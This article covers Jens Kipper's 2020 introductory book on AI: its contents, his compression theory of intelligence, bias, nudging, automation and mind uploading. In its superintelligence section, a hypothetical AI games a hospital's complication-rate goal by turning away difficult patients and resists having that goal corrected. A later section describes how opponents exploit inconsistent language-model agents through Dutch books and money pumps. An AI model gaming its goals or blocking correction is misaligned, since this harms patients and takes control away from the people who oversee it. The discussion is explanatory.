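# Jens Kipper's "Künstliche Intelligenz – Fluch oder Segen?" (2020): contents, argument and reception

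## The book, its intended readers and its reception

Jens Kipper's *Künstliche Intelligenz – Fluch oder Segen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: Curse or Blessing?", 2020) is a short German introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. Kipper is a philosopher at the University of Rochester in New York State, and his publisher is J.B. Metzler of Stuttgart, part of Springer Nature. He explains how modern AI works and argues that it will bring great social upheavals that people can still shape. In the second chapter, *Was KI ist, wie sie funktioniert und was sie kann*, Kipper defines AI as any intelligent system that was created by a human or another AI, as opposed to one that arose through natural processes such as evolution.

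The paperback came out on 7 March 2020 and the e-book three days later, at €9.99. The book is small, with seven pages of front matter, 95 pages of text and a single black-and-white illustration, on pages of about 20 by 13 centimetres. Its eight chapters average fewer than twelve pages each. Metzler advertises an explanation of what AI can do "today", which means the beginning of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

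### The series

Metzler publishes the book in a series called #philosophieorientiert (roughly "philosophically oriented"). Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher in Cologne, edits the series with an advisory board of ten. The board members' listed fields include ethics, political philosophy, philosophy of mind and philosophy of science, but not technology or computing.

Metzler prints the series' statement of purpose at the front of Schöne-Seifert's *Beim Sterben helfen – dürfen wir das?* (2020), a sister volume on assisted dying. The statement starts from questions in politics and ordinary life that empirical data alone cannot answer, such as whether we may help people to die, whether we can trust our feelings, or how many refugees a country should take in. Many people conclude that the answers are a matter of opinion or worldview. The series is meant to oppose that conclusion, and its authors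 are to show that good arguments can justify and defend an answer. They are also to take a clear position and write so that anyone can follow without prior knowledge.

Bettina Schöne-Seifert, a medical ethicist in Münster, provides an example. In her first sentence she calls her treatise a brief defence of assisted suicide, and a few pages later she states her thesis that helping someone who has freely decided on suicide is permissible, both morally and as a matter of legal policy. She devotes a chapter to objections of principle. She also says that the series format lets her carry out her plan only in outline, that she cannot answer every critic, and that she leaves out difficult cases such as children and psychiatric patients. Kipper had to work in the same format on an arguably wider subject.

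His subject also fits the series less neatly than hers does. Whether assisted suicide is permissible is entirely a moral question, but predicting whether AI will transform society depends largely on the kind of empirical data that the series sets aside. The philosophical work begins with asking which changes would be good and for whom.

### Jens Kipper

Kipper came to AI from the philosophy of language and mind. He took his doctorate at Cologne in 2012 and later joined the faculty at Bielefeld. According to a University of Rochester profile, he taught courses on perception, scientific explanation, consciousness and mental content at these two universities. Rochester then hired him as an assistant professor, the rank he held when the book appeared. Its *Jens Kipper* page now lists him as an associate professor.

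Much of Kipper's research concerns two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning and the subject of his 2012 book *A Two-Dimensionalist Guide to Conceptual Analysis*. On this theory, a linguistic expression has two "intensions", or layers of meaning, one of which captures what follows from the expression a priori, without observing the world. In the Rochester profile, Kipper connects the theory to machines. Some information is objective, such as a city's geographic coordinates, which are the same for everybody. Other information is "self-locating" because it places someone in relation to something else, as when one speaker says that the other is two metres away. Whether that is true depends on where the speaker is, and it changes as people move. A self-driving car gets its objective position from GPS, but it must also know where it is relative to the cars around it and combine the two kinds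 of information. Kipper uses the theory to study how that coordination works.

He has also worked in applied ethics, mostly medical ethics. In 2007 he and several colleagues wrote in the *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, a journal for German doctors, about abnormalities that researchers find by chance when they scan volunteers' brains. They argued that a research study creates no doctor–patient relationship, so volunteers need to know that nobody is examining the scans for a diagnosis, and must agree in advance to be told of any abnormalities found. In 2010 he published *Forschungsethik*, an introductory textbook on research ethics, with Michael Fuchs, Thomas Heinemann and others. Metzler published this book too, and a Japanese translation followed in 2013.

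Several of Kipper's later papers deal with AI and ethics. In the same year as the book, he co-wrote a primer on AI for orthopaedic surgeons, another readership with no training in the field. He and his co-authors see uses for AI in image recognition, risk prediction and clinical decisions, but leave open whether it does better than traditional statistics. In 2021 he published a paper on nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging, argue that nudges do little harm to freedom because people can easily resist them and because some nudging is inevitable. Kipper rejects both arguments and asks how people's autonomy is affected when information technology makes nudges more effective, more individual and more common. For a 2025 conference in Paris, he, Anson Kahng and Alina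 Chadwick examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They studied how an opponent can exploit a model whose probability judgements contradict one another or whose preferences are circular, and they propose an extra layer of software that corrects both faults.

At Rochester, Kipper introduced a course on the philosophy of AI. He had taught one in Germany to philosophy students, but the American class also drew students of computer science, engineering and economics. He told the university that the class discusses the future of jobs, privacy and bias, and that he is not a computer scientist and depends on exchanges with people who are. He therefore seems to write as a specialist on the concepts and ethics of AI and as a well-informed non-specialist on the technology. Randall Curren, who chaired the department when Kipper arrived, describes the philosophy of AI as a spectrum,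 with the nature of intelligence at one end and social and ethical questions at the other. The university presents its new colleague as working at both ends.

### Readers and thesis

Metzler advertises Kipper's book as a help to people who want to make up their minds about AI. The publisher calls it a guide to critical engagement with the subject, and describes it as concise on the economic, ethical and social implications and "konkret und fallbezogen" (concrete and case-based). The advertisement also offers "everything about artificial intelligence", which is impossible in 95 small pages.

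The promise of an accessible book is easier to believe. Kipper (2020) begins the introductory chapter, *Einleitung*, with the claim that AI has already changed our lives. He cites navigation systems, the assistance systems of cars, aircraft and ships, and the robots or thermostats that run on AI in millions of households. Readers need no technical knowledge to recognise these examples. The examples also support the point in the publisher's description that AI is a fixed part of life even though it often works out of sight.

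According to the publisher's summary, Kipper argues that the development of AI will lead to great social upheavals, that whether these are welcome depends on conditions he sets out, and that people can act to steer the changes in the right direction. The summary lists weapons, medicine, science and working life among the areas where he considers AI's effects. A shorter version on his own website has the same structure.

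Kipper therefore gives a conditional answer to the question in his title. AI may prove a curse or a blessing, and people have some influence over which. Critics could doubt his forecast and expect AI to change society only a little, or slowly. They could also accept the forecast but deny that people can steer the outcome, for instance because competition between companies and between states leaves nobody free to do so. The thesis also risks being too safe. The effects of almost any powerful technology depend on how people use it, and Kipper adds to that truism only as far as his conditions are specific.

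### The chapters

The book has a preface, eight numbered chapters, a glossary and a bibliography.

| No. | German title | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Einleitung | Introduction |
| 2 | Was KI ist, wie sie funktioniert und was sie kann | What AI is, how it works and what it can do |
| 3 | Risiken und Chancen, Werte und Verzerrungen | Risks and opportunities, values and biases |
| 4 | Das Ende der Arbeit und die Folgen | The end of work and its consequences |
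| 5 | Superintelligenz und Wertharmonie | Superintelligence and value harmony |
| 6 | Die Digitalisierung des Geistes und die Zukunft der Menschheit | The digitisation of the mind and the future of humanity |
| 7 | Fazit | Conclusion |
| 8 | Ergebnisse und Lehren | Results and lessons |

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field. "Wertharmonie", which is not a common German word, is probably Kipper's term for what writers in English call value alignment, making an AI's goals agree with human values. The digitisation of the mind is the idea of running a human mind on a computer.

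Judging by their titles, the chapters move from existing technology to the distant future. Weapons, medicine and science have no chapters of their own, although the publisher's description features them prominently. The glossary suits a series that assumes no prior knowledge, but it is not standard in the series, since Schöne-Seifert's volume has none.

Only this table of contents, the publisher's description and the abstracts of chapters 1 and 2 are freely available. The titles of chapters 3 to 8 indicate their subjects but not Kipper's position, so his views on those subjects have to come from his articles and interviews.

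### Reception

No reviews or reader ratings of the book have been found. Kipper's own list of publications names a reviewer for his 2012 book, D. Gene Witmer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, but none for this one. By contrast, Precht's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens*, a book on AI by another German philosopher from the same year, had been on the *Spiegel* bestseller list for weeks when Kirschfeld (2020) attacked it in the magazine *Cicero*. Kirschfeld's article, *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, criticized the book for giving a one-sided picture of AI research that looked only at Silicon Valley.

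## How the book explains AI and machine learning

### Natural and artificial intelligence

Kipper thinks it is comparatively easy to say how artificial intelligence differs from natural intelligence. He defines an AI as an intelligent system created by a human or another AI. This definition depends only on a system's origin, not on what it consists of or how it works, so an AI need not learn from data or think as people do. Some borderline cases are awkward. Engineers sometimes produce programs by simulated evolution, in which many variants compete and the winners are copied with small changes. People set up this selection process, so the resulting programs presumably count as created. An exact electronic copy of a human brain is harder to classify, because somebody made the copy but evolution shaped nearly everything about how it thinks.

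The definition of AI relies on the word "intelligent", which raises the larger question of what intelligence is. There is no agreed answer. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions. The question matters even for thermostats, which Kipper mentions in his introduction as household devices run by AI. If every AI is an intelligent system, then whatever controls such a thermostat is intelligent, at least to a very low degree. Anyone who finds that absurd needs either a stricter idea of intelligence or a narrower idea of AI.

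### Learning from examples

Kipper's introduction also lists navigation systems, which can do much of their work with rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Given the length of every road, a program can find the shortest route by a fixed procedure. The same approach fails for recognising a cat in a photograph, because nobody can write rules that cover every cat from every angle. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a program with many adjustable numbers and lets a large set of examples determine their values.

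Most of the well-known advances of the 2010s came from artificial neural networks, a kind of machine-learning system. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. To classify a photograph, the program turns it into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and feeds them into the first layer. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a further step such as replacing negative sums with zero. The last layer's output is the answer, for example a number near 1 for a cat and near 0 for anything else.

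A toy network with two inputs and one output can show how training works. Suppose the inputs for one photograph are 0.9 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1. The output is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. If the photograph shows a cat, the right answer is 1, so the output is 0.75 too low. A common rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, multiplied by the input on that connection. With a fraction of one tenth, the first weight rises by about 0.07 and the second by about 0.02. For the same photograph, the network now produces about 0.31, which is still too low but closer to 1.

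Real networks have millions of weights or more. The program works backwards from the last layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this for very many examples. Engineers then test the network on photographs not used in training, since it may have memorised its examples without learning what cats look like. Kipper stressed the need for large amounts of data when he spoke to the University of Rochester in 2019. Because networks depend on this data, they can also pick up any faults in it, including social biases.

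### A paradox about intuition

Kipper developed a theory of what intelligence requires in a separate paper for philosophers, *Intuition, intelligence, data compression* (Kipper, 2021). He argues that nothing can be intelligent without compressing data, that is, representing information in less space by exploiting its patterns. He uses board games such as chess and Go as his example of problem solving, and treats the programs that play them as a model of human thinking. The paper appeared online in the journal *Synthese* in 2019, before the book, and in a printed supplement in November 2021.

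These programs have two basic components. A value function estimates how good a position is without calculating ahead. The simplest one for chess is the count that beginners learn, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A search function calculates possible moves and replies, assuming that each side plays its best move. Suppose a player can capture a rook but would then lose their queen. Using the value function alone, the program would make the capture because it gains 5 points. Searching one move further reveals a net loss of 4, so the program chooses a move that loses nothing.

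Kipper then compares the value function with human intuition. A strong player looking at a position often sees at once that White is better, before working out any moves and sometimes without being able to say why. According to Kipper, value functions play the same role in a program as intuition does in a person, and work in essentially the same way.

The comparison is more convincing for some programs than for others. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a special-purpose machine. A dedicated team spent ten years on it, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Its engineers programmed most of its chess knowledge by hand, and it searched some 200 million positions a second. One could conclude from its victory that chess does not require intuition. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players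 in 2016, learned to judge positions by training neural networks. Nielsen argues in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that AlphaGo captured elements of human intuition, whereas Deep Blue's technology proved useful for little besides chess.

The paradox comes from a second comparison. Somebody with unlimited time could work out the true result of every position and store the results in a table. The table would be a perfect value function, and the program could choose the move that leads to the best entry without searching. An ordinary value function also takes a position and returns a verdict, so Kipper calls using one a simpler and less accurate form of relying on a lookup table. But people regard good intuition, unlike looking things up in a table, as a sign of intelligence. In a well-known 1981 argument against counting lookup as intelligence, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine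 that converses sensibly by finding each reply in a vast store of prepared conversations. He argued that such a machine has no intelligence of its own.

If intuition works like a value function, and a value function is just a poor table, it is hard to see how intuition could be intelligent, especially if even a perfect table is not.

### Compression as the way out

Kipper's solution is to add a condition about compression. A system's intelligence then depends partly on how it produces its verdicts, as well as on their accuracy. A perfectly accurate table can lack intelligence because it may store every answer separately. Intuition gets good answers from far less stored information, which is possible only if it exploits patterns, so it can be highly intelligent.

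Go shows how large the difference is. Each of the board's 361 points is empty or holds a black or white stone, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Just over one per cent of them are legal, so a complete table would need about 2 × 10^170 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

In the design that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2016, AlphaGo's value network has only about four million weights, most of them in eleven layers, each with 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 (about 332,000) weights. There are some 5 × 10^163 legal positions for every weight, so the network cannot reproduce the complete table, and its estimates are often inexact. But combined with search and a second network that suggested moves, they were good enough to beat one of the best players in the world.

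DeepMind also came across the difference between storing answers and finding patterns. It first trained the value network on positions from human games, with many positions taken from the same game, and the network partly memorised who had won. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself, and the error was about 0.23 on both training and new positions. The first version was closer to a lookup table, although it was no larger than the second. This supports Kipper's distinction, but it also suggests that counting weights is a crude way to measure compression.

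Information theory offers a more exact measure. Under the principle of minimum description length, a learner chooses the model that minimises L(model) + L(data | model), the length of the model plus the length of what it leaves unexplained. If the data are a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, a table has to list all of them, whereas the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes a few words and leaves nothing unexplained. The rule also predicts the next digit, which the table cannot do. Compression therefore helps to explain why a learner can deal with cases it has not seen.

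### Chess and faces

In his interview with the University of Rochester, Kipper explained the theory more simply by comparing human cognition to compressing a photograph to save storage space. The senses take in huge amounts of information every second, more than people can attend to, and much of it is unimportant to them. People cope by picking out the patterns that matter.

He used this to explain why computers still struggled to recognise faces in 1997, when a computer first defeated the world chess champion in a match. Most people would think chess is the more sophisticated task, since small children recognise faces but do not play chess. Kipper explains that recognising a face is difficult because it has a great many features and one has to focus on the right ones, which evolution has made humans particularly good at.

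The explanation is plausible but incomplete. By Kipper's own account, Deep Blue had a value function, so its chess also involved some compression. Chess was easier for programs because human experts could state many of the important patterns, such as the value of a rook, and fast search made up for much of what they left out. Nobody could state the patterns of a face in the same way. Programs became good at recognising faces once neural networks could find those patterns in large collections of photographs, and by the time of the interview, people were already unlocking their phones by looking at them.

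### Objections to the theory

The idea that intelligence is related to compression is older than Kipper's paper. *Compressionism* (Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues, 2015) proposed that data compression is the specific mechanism behind both intelligence and consciousness. Kipper makes the much weaker claim that intelligence requires compression, and his thesis does not cover consciousness.

This modesty protects him from some criticism. *Compression presupposes its object*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues against the view that intelligence simply is compression, after setting out the mathematical case for it. That case includes Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weights every program that might have produced the data by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Kipper can agree that intelligence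 is more than compression. His theory doesn't imply that a program that shrinks photographs is intelligent, even though it compresses data very well.

Compressed lookup tables, such as those for chess endings, are a harder case for Kipper. A set covering positions with seven pieces, counting the kings, takes up about 9.3 terabytes even with sophisticated compression, though it records only wins, draws and losses. Yet consulting it seems no more intelligent than consulting an uncompressed table. This does not refute Kipper, because compression could be necessary for intelligence without being sufficient. But if both the table and the value function involve compression, compression alone cannot explain why only one of them seems intelligent. Kipper needs to specify which kind of compression counts, or how much of it. The obvious candidate is compression that lets a system judge cases nobody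 has entered.

Others would reject the condition. Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. On this measure, only the agent's behaviour matters, so an impossibly large table that always produced the same actions as a brilliant thinker would get the same score. Kipper has to say that the table may not be intelligent at all. Intuitions like Block's support Kipper's view, but someone who cares mainly about what AI will do to society has reason to prefer the behavioural measure, because the table would have the same effects as the thinker.

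In practice the two views will rarely conflict. Kipper points out that every system with limited resources, including every cognitive system, has to compress data to solve complex problems. He counts this in favour of his theory because it fits the facts about real minds. It also means that the compression condition hardly ever excludes a real machine that solves such problems, so the theory gives little help in deciding which of today's AIs are intelligent.

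### What has dated since 2020

Kipper's definition is as usable in 2026 as in 2020 because it mentions no particular technology. The examples in his introduction are still correct but no longer give a typical picture of AI. In all of them, AI is a component of something else, such as a car or a thermostat, and the owner may never think about it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have used AI directly, by asking it questions or giving it work to do. The publisher's remark that AI often operates "im Verborgenen" (out of sight) is now the most dated part of the two abstracts.

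## How the book weighs benefits against harms

### Bias

The title of chapter 3 includes "Verzerrung" (distortion), a common German word for bias. In 2019, Kipper told the University of Rochester that neural networks will repeat in their judgements the racial and gender biases of the society their training data come from. He added that people tend to think of machines as neutral and might not even notice the bias.

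Suppose a company has interviewed 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications and hired 40 of the men and 20 of the women. An engineer trains a network on these records to predict who gets a job. Favouring men fits the records better than treating both groups alike, so training adjusts the network's weights in that direction. Deleting the applicants' sex from the records may not help, because the network can often infer it from other details, such as a career break. The usual test on records held back from training doesn't reveal the bias either, because those records contain the same preference for men. The biased network therefore scores better than a fair one would.

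Other writers see AI partly as a remedy for bias. *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a German discussion paper for a foundation in the effective altruism movement, points out that human experts habitually overestimate their own abilities. Engineers can build an AI without such errors of thinking. The paper also describes a program that rates bank customers' creditworthiness and discriminates against certain groups, although nobody programmed it to. A program may therefore never be overconfident and still copy an old injustice from its data. It is at least easier to check than a loan officer, since the bank can submit the same application twice with only the name changed.

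Whether anyone makes such checks depends on the rules for using AI. Mannino and colleagues adopt four principles from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Experts should be able to understand how an AI works, and to predict what it will do, early enough to intervene in both cases. The AI should be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. The first two principles are difficult to meet with large neural networks, because their "reasons" are spread over millions of weights.

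### Nudging on a large scale

In a later book chapter, *Nudging and Freedom* (2023), Kipper discusses a harm that can arise without faulty data. He argues that when nudges are highly individualised, very common and very effective, they can compromise people's freedom by undermining their control over their own actions. Digital environments are ideal for such nudges.

The scale matters because someone who receives many nudges is likely to give in to some, even if each is easy to resist, as the standard defence holds. If someone has a 95 per cent chance of resisting each nudge and an app delivers 100 of them, each working independently, the chance of resisting them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Tailoring nudges to the individual reduces this chance further by lowering the 95 per cent.

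Kipper's objection to nudges concerns control, so it can apply even when they lead people to do sensible things, such as saving more or exercising regularly. It is less clear how much weight the objection deserves for nudges that people have chosen for themselves, such as a reminder to take their medicine.

### Medicine, science and weapons

Outside the book, Kipper has published a detailed assessment of AI in medicine, in a 2020 article for orthopaedic surgeons that he wrote with Thomas Myers and others. He has not published a similar assessment of AI in science or weapons.

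Kipper and his co-authors write that AI in medicine needs large data sets, powerful computers, cloud computing and the open-source development of algorithms. One use they mention is payment models that fit the individual patient. They think AI could also help with some of the causes of medical mistakes and of burnout among doctors. But they see unresolved questions about ethical use and regulation, and about whether AI is clinically better than traditional statistics and decision-making.

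Mannino and colleagues are more confident about medicine. They cite estimates that treatment errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and research showing that statistical inference usually beats the judgement of human experts. They therefore welcome Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and that hospitals could rent from 2013 to help diagnose cancer. But the research they cite supports statistical methods in general. A hospital might get much of the same benefit from a simple formula with five or six variables, which is cheaper and which a doctor can check by hand. A neural network is worth having only if it does better than the formula. Watson's later history is also a reason not to judge a medical system by its success elsewhere, since IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022 after years of disappointing results.

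The obvious benefit to science is that programs find patterns in more data than anyone could read, though the publisher's description of the book gives no example. Under Kipper's theory of intelligence, this would be a form of compression. However, a network can use a pattern to make good predictions without any scientist understanding the pattern.

With weapons, Mannino and colleagues fear most that algorithms will interact at high speed in ways nobody foresaw. They give an example from the stock market in 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and some important shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes, then returned to their old price. They argue that such a recovery is less likely after a comparable failure between armed systems. Supporters of autonomous weapons usually reply that machines keep soldiers out of danger. This benefits the side that has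 the weapons, but it does not reduce the risk of an escalation that neither side ordered.

### The end of work

Chapter 4 deals with whether automation will cause mass unemployment, the subject on which forecasts have failed most often. *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*, a German book on the labour market, traces the idea back to Karl Marx, who speculated about fully automated factories, and to John Maynard Keynes, who in the 1930s predicted technological unemployment. Technology has since simplified a great deal of work and replaced some of it, but total employment has not fallen. Automation was at most a partial cause of the mass unemployment in the 1930s and from the 1970s to the 2000s.

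Mannino and colleagues know this record and still take the forecast seriously. They cite a 2013 analysis according to which 47 per cent of jobs in the United States would very probably be automatable within ten to twenty years. The figure covers what machines could do, but employers may not use them because of cost or because customers want to deal with a person. The period runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge the estimate. But the analysis counted creative work, such as fashion design, among the hardest to automate, which already looks doubtful now that programs that write and draw are ordinary office tools.

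The historical argument depends on displaced workers being able to find other jobs. Farm machinery replaced farm workers, who found jobs in factories and later in offices because machines could not yet do that work. If AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do, displaced workers may no longer have other jobs to move to. *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* gives good evidence that they have found other work until now, but this is weaker evidence about the effects of machines that can also do office work.

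If the forecast is right, whether the end of work is welcome depends largely on who receives the income from the machines. Mannino and colleagues expect the average standard of living to rise but see no guarantee that even a majority will benefit. For example, suppose ten people each earn €30,000, and automation leaves one of them with €400,000 and the other nine with €10,000 each. Their average income rises to €49,000, but nine of the ten are poorer.

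Kipper recommends examining two remedies for lost income. An unconditional basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. A negative income tax pays people with low earnings a share of the gap between their earnings and a threshold. With a threshold of €20,000 and a rate of one half, someone without earnings receives €10,000. Someone who earns €10,000 receives €5,000 and has €15,000 in all, so working still raises a person's income. Both schemes replace only income, so people who lose their jobs would still lose other things they value about work, such as the company of colleagues or the feeling of being needed.

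### Superintelligence and Wertharmonie

Kipper gives superintelligence one of his eight chapters. Other German introductions for general readers sometimes cover it in a few pages near the end and conclude that it is not in sight. They can point out that most AI research has aimed at systems for particular tasks, and that nobody has known how to build a machine as flexible as a human being. They also warn that overestimating AI is itself harmful, because people then use it where it fails, and because inflated promises have repeatedly led to "AI winters" in which funding collapsed.

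The first of these reasons is much weaker in 2026, because the leading models are general-purpose systems that write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. The warning about overestimation still applies to individual uses of AI, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

Mannino and colleagues argue that AI is a cause for concern because humans dominate the planet through their intelligence, and an AI might one day exceed them as far as they exceed chimpanzees. Its goals could be almost anything, and humans would find only a tiny fraction of the possible goals ethical. The argument doesn't require the AI to hate people or to be conscious.

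Goals that are only slightly wrong can also be dangerous, and they can look sensible as long as a system can think of only a few ways to reach them. Suppose a hospital has 100 routine patients, of whom 2 per cent suffer complications, and 20 difficult ones, of whom 30 per cent do. It expects eight complications among 120 patients, or 6.7 per cent, and its managers ask an AI to reduce the rate. A weak system might suggest better hygiene. A more capable one also discovers that turning away the difficult patients would immediately lower the rate to 2 per cent.

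In terms of game-playing programs, the value function is slightly wrong and the search function has improved. A stronger search considers more options, including the ones that the value function overrates most. The hospital's managers would notice and change the instruction. However, a superintelligent system could foresee that this change would stop it from reaching its present goal, which gives it a reason to prevent the change.

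Value alignment, the probable meaning of "Wertharmonie", would solve this problem. The word could also describe a weaker condition, in which the AI's goals differ from ours but do not conflict with them. A chess program meets that condition today, because winning at chess harms no one. A superintelligence with the same goal might not, since it could use ever more electricity and computers to play better. Even value alignment leaves open whose values should count. Mannino and colleagues ask what a self-driving car should do if it can avoid hitting several pedestrians only by endangering its passenger. People disagree about such cases, which fall under the topic of Kipper's 2022 chapter, *The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*.

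How seriously one takes these risks depends partly on how one treats small probabilities. Mannino and colleagues argue that a very large harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A one per cent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than most disasters that are certain to happen would cause. Critics can reply that nobody knows how to estimate the one per cent, and that the same reasoning lets any sufficiently terrible scenario outweigh known problems. This objection is strong against risks that have no mechanism, but weaker here because programs already exploit badly chosen goals in small ways.

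### Coherent language models

Kipper wrote about language models in a 2023 essay, *Wir müssen über Sprachmodelle reden* ("We need to talk about language models"), and again in his paper for the 2025 conference in Paris. The paper deals with a more immediate safety problem than superintelligence. Companies increasingly use language models as agents, for example in automated negotiations, where an opponent can exploit the models' inconsistencies.

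The two standard ways to do so are the Dutch book and the money pump. In a Dutch book, the opponent offers bets that together guarantee a loss. If a model gives a probability of 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain, 60 cents should be a fair price by its estimates for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. It buys both for €1.20 and gets back €1 whatever the weather. In a money pump, a model prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A. The opponent charges a small fee for each switch, and after three switches the model is back with its original supplier and has less money.

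The philosopher Simon Goldstein has argued that the architecture of language models makes such inconsistencies unavoidable in principle. Kipper, Anson Kahng and Alina Chadwick put the remedy outside the model, in what they call a rationality layer, so it might work even if Goldstein is right. To get consistent probabilities, the layer samples the model's answers. In the simplest case, 55 answers of "rain" and 45 of "no rain" would give probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, which add up to 100. For preferences, the layer uses a voting rule. Roughly, the rule repeatedly divides the options into a higher and a lower group so that as many majority preferences as possible agree with the division. This produces a ranking without circles, and people can follow how it came about.

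Such a layer protects the model's user from being cheated but has little to do with whether the model's goals are good. A consistent agent can still pursue bad goals, and may do so more effectively because nobody can trick it out of its money.

### Copying a mind

Chapter 6 discusses the digitisation of the mind, which nobody can yet carry out. A machine would scan a person's brain in enough detail to build a software copy with the same memories and personality. The attraction is a kind of immortality, since software can move to a new computer when the old one fails.

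The procedure could let someone survive only if a person can exist without a human body. Kipper raised this question in the title of a 2016 essay for the Swiss philosophy portal Philosophie.ch, *Muss ich ein Mensch sein?* ("Must I be a human?"). *Mensch*, a dossier from the same portal, explains that John Locke distinguished the human being, an animal of a certain shape, from the person, a thinking being that persists through its memories. It adds that if persons are mental things, as mentalism holds, a person could survive the death of their body, and there could be persons who are not human.

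Derek Parfit's story of the teletransporter is the standard test, and Gasser begins *Personale Identität, Verkörperung und Personentransfers* with it. A traveller presses a green button on Earth, and a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording their exact state. A machine on Mars then builds a replica from new material. The replica remembers pressing the button and believes he is the traveller. But the machine could also build two replicas. They would be two different people, so they cannot both be identical with the traveller, and neither has a better claim. Someone who thinks memories are enough for survival therefore has to add that there must be only one copy, or accept, as Parfit did, that identity is not what matters in survival.

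In a paper on personal identity, Kipper asks why such stories leave people undecided. In the great majority of scenarios, people can conceive both that the later person is the earlier one and that they are different people. He thinks the concept of a person explains this. Mental substances, such as souls, settle who is who if they exist, but there can still be persons if they don't. So even a complete description of the scan and software used in uploading omits whether there is a soul and where it goes, which could decide whether the upload is the same person. Kipper concludes that there is reason to doubt the way philosophers usually set up these thought experiments.

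His argument makes it harder for people on either side to appeal confidently to their intuitions. It is less helpful to readers who are sure that there are no souls, because they still have to choose between memory, body and other criteria.

It is also unclear whether the copy would have the same mental life. Gasser (2020), in *I0I00I0II ... Ich, digital?*, objects that uploading leaves out the essential role of the body and relies on a simplified picture of human beings as biological, psychological and social creatures. Supporters could respond by simulating a body and its surroundings as well. That would meet part of the objection, but it would be a much larger task than copying a brain.

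The possible harms follow from these uncertainties. If the scan destroys the brain and the copy is somebody else, the customer dies. If the copy is conscious, it may suffer, and its owner could run it many times. Mannino and colleagues want ethics committees, like those for animal experiments, to supervise research on self-improving, brain-like AI that will probably be able to suffer.

### Recommendations

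Kipper ends the book with a conclusion and a chapter of lessons. In his own description of the book, he promises to show how "we" can shape the coming upheavals for the better, and his other writings suggest several groups he might mean. In the orthopaedics article, he and his co-authors want surgeons to take charge of AI, just as they once had to learn the business side of medicine. The rationality layer is a task for developers. Kipper also sketches ways to avoid both the development and the use of large-scale nudges. Most readers of an introductory book are neither surgeons nor developers, so their influence has to come mainly through politics.

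Mannino and colleagues call on governments to fund research on AI safety and to collaborate internationally, on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to reduce the risk of an arms race. They reject a ban on all risky AI research because it would drive the work into countries with lower safety standards. The same problem could affect any strict national rule, including one against manipulative nudges or autonomous weapons, unless competing countries adopt it together.
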